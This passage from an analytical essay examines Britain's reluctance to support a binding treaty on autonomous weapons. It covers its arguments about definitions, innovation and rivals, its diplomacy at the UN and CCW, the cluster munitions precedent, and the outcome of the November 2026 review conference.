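The coalition's proposal also has a problem of definition. At a Westminster roundtable on the 2025 defence review, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School suggested that a treaty should protect human control, accountability and moral judgement rather than list prohibited technologies. That would stop the text going out of date, but the treaty would then depend on the term "meaningful human control", which lacks legal clarity, according to the account of the event that UNA-UK republished. More than 40 states,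 including France and Germany, have nevertheless called a set of draft rules ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The government's objection about the missing definition assumes that negotiations would not produce one, and that assumption has become harder to defend as the drafting has advanced.

### A treaty would hold back useful technology

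The coalition's letter of November 2020, which Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* reproduces, also asked what "humanitarian benefits" the government expected from automating parts of targeting, and what examples or experience supported the claim. The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied that a binding instrument which hampered the legitimate development and use of technology that helps armies comply with the law "would be counterproductive". The reasoning is:

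1. Some autonomous technology can help armed forces spare civilians.
2. A binding treaty would hamper that technology.
3. So a treaty would be counterproductive.

The first premise is plausible, since a better sensor might distinguish a lorry from a rocket launcher when a tired gunner could not. But the ministry's reply gave no examples, and Article 36 was disappointed to get only a general statement about compliance.

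The government's reply said that a treaty which hampered good technology would be a bad one, which hardly anyone would dispute. It did not say that any ban would have this effect, but UNA-UK reasonably took it to mean that, since officials had already said, as quoted by Amnesty International UK, that a ban would "prejudice legitimate technological advances". UNA-UK answered that a ban need not stop technology that protects civilians, and asked the government to publish any research it had done on how a treaty would affect such technology.

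How much a treaty would restrict depends on its terms. The coalition's version would allow many autonomous weapons but stop work on those that target people, including any that might prove better than soldiers at distinguishing lawful targets. For example, anyone who expects machines to become better than soldiers at recognising a surrender has a real objection to that part of the treaty. To make that objection, the government would have to argue openly for such weapons, which it did not do in its reply.

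Campaigners also say that technology firms want clearer law. In their December 2021 letter, the campaigners named Mustafa Suleyman, Elon Musk and Jeffrey Dean among the leaders calling for strong international rules, and reported that technology workers wanted protection against others turning their research into weapons. This is some evidence that regulation would not deter civilian AI companies, but weaker evidence about arms manufacturers, which would bear most of the cost.

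### The comparison with autonomous ships

The coalition thought the government was being inconsistent. Ministers said that new law on autonomous weapons could stifle innovation, yet they wanted new law on autonomous ships to stop "regulatory hurdles becoming a blocker for the pace of innovation". UNA-UK called the two positions "wholly at odds".

The government's proposals to legislate for autonomous ships and its opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons are less at odds than they look. The Department for Transport's *Future of Transport Regulatory Review* (2023) explains that operators must fit these ships into existing regulations through exemptions or proof of equivalence, which becomes more complicated as ships get larger or more autonomous. New legislation would give them a clear legal way to operate. An autonomous weapon that Britain's lawyers have approved faces no comparable obstacle,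 and the main purpose of a treaty would be to forbid some weapons and restrict others. In addition, the shipping proposals are for civilian vessels. The department expects the navy to follow them where practicable, but the navy would have no legal duty to do so.

A Royal Navy legal adviser drew a similar distinction in evidence to a parliamentary committee in November 2021, published by UK Parliament. The adviser said that humanitarian law already requires a review of new weapons, whereas the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention regulating uncrewed autonomous vessels. The government can consistently believe that the law of the sea has a gap and humanitarian law does not.

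The department's approach to autonomous ships is a better reply to the argument about definitions. In its consultation, 27 of 50 respondents accepted its proposed definition of an autonomous ship and 19 rejected it. Many of those who objected feared that it would cover conventional ships with an autopilot, much as a loose definition of an autonomous weapon covers a ship's missile defence. The department did not regard this disagreement as a reason to do without a law. It had kept its definition "intentionally broad" and planned to refine it in later regulations as international understanding improved.

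International rules on autonomous ships have since moved faster than British ones. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships after nearly a decade of work. Under the code a human master remains responsible for the ship overall, even from ashore. The code is voluntary, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), but the agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in 2032. Starting with a voluntary code gives some support to the government's preference for guidance before binding law, although the IMO has set a date for the binding version. In Britain, the transport minister Keir Mather was still promising in March 2026 to legislate "when parliamentary time allows", according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Marine Systems*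 (2026). The coalition had quoted the same phrase from the government in 2022.

### Rivals will not keep to the rules

The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 says that Britain's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards" in developing or using new military technology. Campbell-Savours quoted this to Pollard in June 2025 and asked what the government was doing about the possible harms. Pollard agreed that adversaries might use AI in malign ways, and concluded that Britain should keep to its own legal obligations and values and take part in international talks. Neither the quoted sentence nor his answer says that Britain should therefore refuse a treaty.

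The previous, Conservative government came much closer to saying so. In its 2024 reply to the Lords committee, it predicted that adversaries would "use international pressure and legal instruments to constrain legitimate research and development" while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. The argument there was:

1. Potential adversaries have made no commitment to human control and are unlikely to behave responsibly.
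2. They will use treaties to restrain states that keep their word.
3. Britain needs "freedom of action" to develop lawful defences against them.
4. So Britain should avoid a treaty that would limit this freedom.

Ministers did not state the last step of the argument, but they seem to have intended it, since they were explaining why they would not adopt a definition that might lead to a treaty.

The second premise fits badly with how states have behaved. Edwards quotes the head of Stop Killer Robots as saying that Russia, the United States and Israel oppose a binding instrument. If Russia saw a treaty mainly as a way to constrain Britain, it would probably support one. The first premise is much more believable, but it damages the government's argument from existing law. A state that would cheat on a new treaty can also ignore the Geneva Conventions, and Burt's assurance that the law would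 prevent anyone from developing these weapons assumed that other states would obey it.

Article 36 argued in 2013 that a prohibition stigmatises a weapon, which makes even states that do not join less likely to develop and use it. The December 2021 letter added that earlier disarmament treaties had prevented widespread proliferation and reduced risks to soldiers as well as civilians. The coalition does not claim that every state would comply. A ban can work even if Russia rejects it, for example by making manufacturers reluctant to sell a weapon or allies reluctant to fight beside an army that uses it.

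Two figures from the defence establishment made a related case. Sir David Omand, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said Britain had a national interest in getting others to share its approach. Admiral Lord West said that since Britain had renounced lethal autonomous weapons, it should make its policy "the international norm", in law if possible. Article 36's *UK and other states must set out clear policy* quotes both. If Britain is going to forgo these weapons anyway, it loses little by asking others to promise the same, and it gains a rule to cite against those who break it.

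Their point applies well to weapons outside human control, which Britain says it does not want whatever its rivals do. It does not settle whether Britain should give up weapons that target people, because Britain has made no separate promise about those. The Conversation's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025) argues that competitors' conduct should not lower British standards, because ethics is also "about who we are". A minister might agree and still worry that an army that had given up automatic sentries and anti-personnel drones would face one that had not. Over many years, a stigma might discourage an opponent from buying such weapons, but it would not protect British soldiers from the ones that opponent already had.

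## What Britain has done at the United Nations

Britain has often supported continued talks on autonomous weapons and non-binding guidance, but up to the autumn of 2026 it had not publicly supported a binding treaty. Talks commit Britain to little more than sending diplomats. Guidance sets out principles or good practices that states say they will follow, but a state that ignores them breaks no law. A treaty would be legally binding on every state that joined it.

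Diplomats sometimes choose words that blur these categories. From 2023 to 2026 the CCW's expert group worked under a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states that wanted only guidance work on the text without agreeing to a treaty, even though states that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft.

### Guidance instead of law

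In March 2022 Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing non-binding principles and good practices. The proposal restated existing law and listed measures a careful army would take anyway, such as reviewing and testing its weapons and training the people who use them. Britain also separately proposed a compendium of good practice. UNA-UK noted that British diplomats wanted states to work together on "best practices" for human control of these weapons.

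In October 2022 Britain was one of 70 states that made a joint statement at the General Assembly supporting continued talks. They said that people should keep appropriate control over weapons and that states should adopt suitable rules and measures, but did not say that these should be binding. Britain and the United States could therefore sign alongside Austria, which wants a treaty.

The following year Britain, the United States, Australia and others submitted a paper of "draft articles" on prohibitions and other measures, based on existing humanitarian law. The paper looked like a treaty, but the group opposed writing such standards into a new legal instrument, according to Minor (2024) in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*. Minor also thought that some of what the group had written about human control would be useful in such an instrument. If she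 is right, Britain objected less to the content of possible rules than to making them binding.

States can agree on guidance faster than a treaty and revise it as the technology changes, and governments that would never sign anything binding may still accept it. Guidance also suits a government that believes existing law is sufficient and armies only need help applying it. But it does little to address Britain's worry about rivals, because a state with no respect for ethical standards is unlikely to be restrained by a list of good practices, and critics could not accuse it of breaking the law for ignoring the list. In 2022 ministers told the Bishop of Oxford that their priority was "setting clear international norms". The coalition replied that a treaty was the strongest tool for doing so.

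In November 2023, Britain was among the 164 states that voted in committee for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Britain said in its 2024 reply that the law had no gap, so its vote supported talks rather than a treaty. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a further resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of support for a binding law, because a state can vote for more discussion and still oppose a treaty.

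### Lobbying the Labour government

Campaigners had reason to expect more from the Labour government that took office in July 2024. Its Defence Secretary, John Healey, had promised in 2021 to "lead moves in the UN to negotiate new multilateral arms controls", including for AI. Minor quoted this promise in a paper for Article 36 in July 2024. She asked ministers to drop their predecessors' claim that a treaty would threaten British defence, and to support negotiations through the General Assembly. She argued that Britain would not be breaking with its allies, because Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand already supported a legally binding instrument.

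In September Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, told the General Assembly that states were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would "lead again". When ministers were asked a month later whether this meant a treaty on autonomous weapons, a defence minister did not answer directly, but said Britain was working "constructively and proactively" on the mandate for the Geneva talks.

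In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement in Geneva for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the statement, but Britain did not. Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36 that joining was "a very low level of ask", which was a fair description. His organisation considers a ban on weapons that target people critical, but the draft did not contain one and he did not expect states to add it soon. The campaigners were prepared to start without half of the prohibition they wanted, and the 42 states had not specified that the instrument must be binding.

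That November an MP asked the Foreign Office whether it supported negotiating a treaty in 2027. Stephen Doughty, the minister who replied, did not say yes or no. He called the CCW "the appropriate forum" and said Britain was encouraging agreement on "appropriate norms and standards".

UNA-UK reported that several speakers at the Westminster roundtable on the 2025 defence review urged Britain to side with Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Costa Rica. The panel members all agreed that an operator who has only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control. If so, a treaty would also have to cover some weapons that technically have a human in the loop. Noah Sylvia, of the defence think tank RUSI, warned that many commanders had little contact with the people who work on humanitarian law.

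Pressure has also come from the right. On 5 June 2026 the Conservative peer Baroness Helic told the Lords that autonomous weapons might be as significant as nuclear arms, but were cheap and much harder to contain. She asked whether ministers would commit to meaningful human control whenever weapons kill, and whether they backed other countries' attempts to restrict or ban fully autonomous weapons. Langford's report on the debate for the UK Defence Journal includes her questions but no ministerial answer.

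Andy Bailey, who had spoken for the British coalition at the roundtable, started a public petition called *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*. It opened on Parliament's website on 16 October 2026, a month before states were due to decide on negotiations. It needed 10,000 signatures to get a government response and had 212 by early November. Many people tell pollsters they dislike killer robots, but few seem to have heard of the petition or cared enough to sign it, so a minister could safely ignore it.

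Four days after the petition opened, the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran replied to a Conservative MP, Stuart Anderson, who had asked how Britain was working with others "to regulate" military AI. Her answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed the following:

- a UN resolution on military AI, which Britain co-sponsored, and a report by the Secretary-General, to which it contributed;
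- follow-up discussions at the UN on opportunities, risks and practical ways to reduce the risks;
- the Responsible AI in the Military Domain process, a series of international meetings that Britain also co-sponsors;
- work with NATO allies on the responsible use of AI.

All of these are talks or guidance. Kumaran did not mention a treaty or the conference on autonomous weapons due the following month, but Anderson had asked about military AI in general, most of which is not weapons.

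### Where to negotiate

In his answer, Doughty gave the government's main reason for insisting on Geneva, which is that the CCW is "inclusive, expert and consensus based", so its conclusions will have the most impact. Russia, China and the United States all take part. Rules they had helped to write would probably benefit British soldiers more than a treaty among countries with few advanced weapons.

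The coalition replies that states that oppose rules can use the consensus requirement to block them. Minor blamed the deadlock largely on Russia, which she said was in effect vetoing progress, and argued that a treaty among willing states could still influence those outside it. Russia's own statements lend her some support. In September 2026 its delegate called the CCW the "best possible platform" and said that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. A state that wants no new law has good reason to prefer the CCW, though that does not make Britain wrong to prefer it.

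Even when states adopt a CCW protocol by consensus, it binds only those that join it. Britain did not ratify the protocol on explosive remnants of war until November 2024, 21 years after its adoption. A government that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could let the others adopt it and then stay out, but the consensus rule also allows it to block adoption.

The rule can hold up even routine business. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, and delegations skipped the general debate. In the United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025), British diplomats said they were disappointed that the meeting had dealt only with administration and procedure. They still called the CCW "the best forum" for autonomous weapons, and the expert group's progress supported this view, since its discussions had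 become much more detailed after its chair introduced a draft text in 2024.

Britain has also discouraged moving the discussion outside the CCW. In May 2025, when states met in New York to discuss autonomous weapons, it helped lead a joint statement calling the CCW the world's "best opportunity to make progress". Article 36 thought the real purpose was to keep the subject out of New York, and was annoyed that Britain was willing to lead on this but not on negotiations in Geneva four months later. The statement's claim is reasonable enough, but less convincing from a government that then declined to join 42 states in asking for progress at the CCW.

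### The cluster munitions precedent

The coalition's favourite counterexamples are the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW. After the CCW's parties failed to agree in November 2006 to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway invited willing governments to meet in Oslo the following February. Britain went, although it preferred to negotiate in the CCW, and it tried to exempt some of its own cluster munitions from the ban. In May 2008, in the last days of the negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. States adopted the treaty that week. Russia, China and the United States have never joined it.

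Britain has bypassed a blocked CCW before, and accepted a ban that its most heavily armed rivals rejected. In the 2025 working paper, it describes the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as a crucial part of humanitarian disarmament and promises to keep urging other states to join. That position is hard to reconcile with the idea that a treaty is worth little unless the military powers agree to it.

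The precedent is also weaker because cluster munitions had killed and injured civilians for decades, so campaigners could point to victims, and because Brown was giving up old weapons rather than ones his forces planned to rely on in future. Reuters reported in March 2026 (Le Poidevin) that European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over threats from Russia. The British working paper noted that more states would soon be bound only by the CCW's older and weaker landmine protocol. This is a good argument for the CCW, because strict rules may protect fewer people than modest ones if governments abandon them when they feel threatened.

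### The November 2026 conference

On 4 September 2026 the expert group finished its three-year mandate by adopting a set of elements by consensus. These describe the weapons, confirm that humanitarian law applies to them, require human judgement and control, and include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes and had important paragraphs deleted. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states had by then said they would negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

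States met the following week to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, which would decide what came next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would settle nothing. Britain's delegate called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work and looked forward to "a new mandate", but did not say what it should be for. The delegate also wanted a way forward that would "command broad support" and "preserve the consensus" of the week before. A proposal to negotiate already had broad support, but preserving consensus ruled out anything Russia would reject.

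By this time the global campaign was also concentrating on Geneva. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments to seek a mandate there to negotiate a protocol. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed such a mandate in October. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable.

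The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to object to observers such as the European Union speaking, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Once discussion started, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

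The text then got weaker, mostly in closed meetings. The table is based on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he describes the sequence of drafts in detail.

| When | Proposed mandate | What states would have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October, from the seven states | Negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 | To draft a treaty within a year |
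| 23 October, from Schialer | Negotiate a protocol over 30 days in 2027 and 2028 | To draft a treaty within two years |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Nothing yet, with the rival wordings still in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | To draft a treaty, mainly to specify and codify existing law |
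| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | That some of the text would be binding |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | On the kind of rules, but not their legal force |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | On neither |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold says both Russia and the United States spent the week weakening the text. The talks will run until 2028. According to NPR, their outcome could be legally binding or optional. If the parties want to adopt it as a protocol, any one of them can still refuse.

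Campaigners were scathing about the result, but it goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted states to do much more by the end of 2026.

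Britain's part in those last hours is unclear. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian reported on 21 November that Britain was among the states resisting a binding law, but also that NATO states were open to a protocol. These statements conflict unless Britain was an exception among NATO states. Løvold and ABC News both name Russia and the United States as obstacles, but not Britain. Britain's September statement is also ambiguous, because a delegate who asks for a mandate with broad support could be hoping for a protocol or for something weaker.

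The result matches everything Britain had publicly asked for: a new mandate inside the CCW, with consensus intact and no promise of a treaty. This does not prove that Britain worked for the weaker text, because a state that wanted a protocol might also have accepted it at half past three in the morning rather than leave with nothing.

States that want binding rules without waiting for Russia can now negotiate them outside the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the expert group, had warned of a breakaway treaty in March. If Austria or another government invites willing states to begin negotiating one, Britain will have to decide whether to join. It faced the same choice over cluster munitions in 2007, when it went to the Oslo talks despite preferring the CCW.
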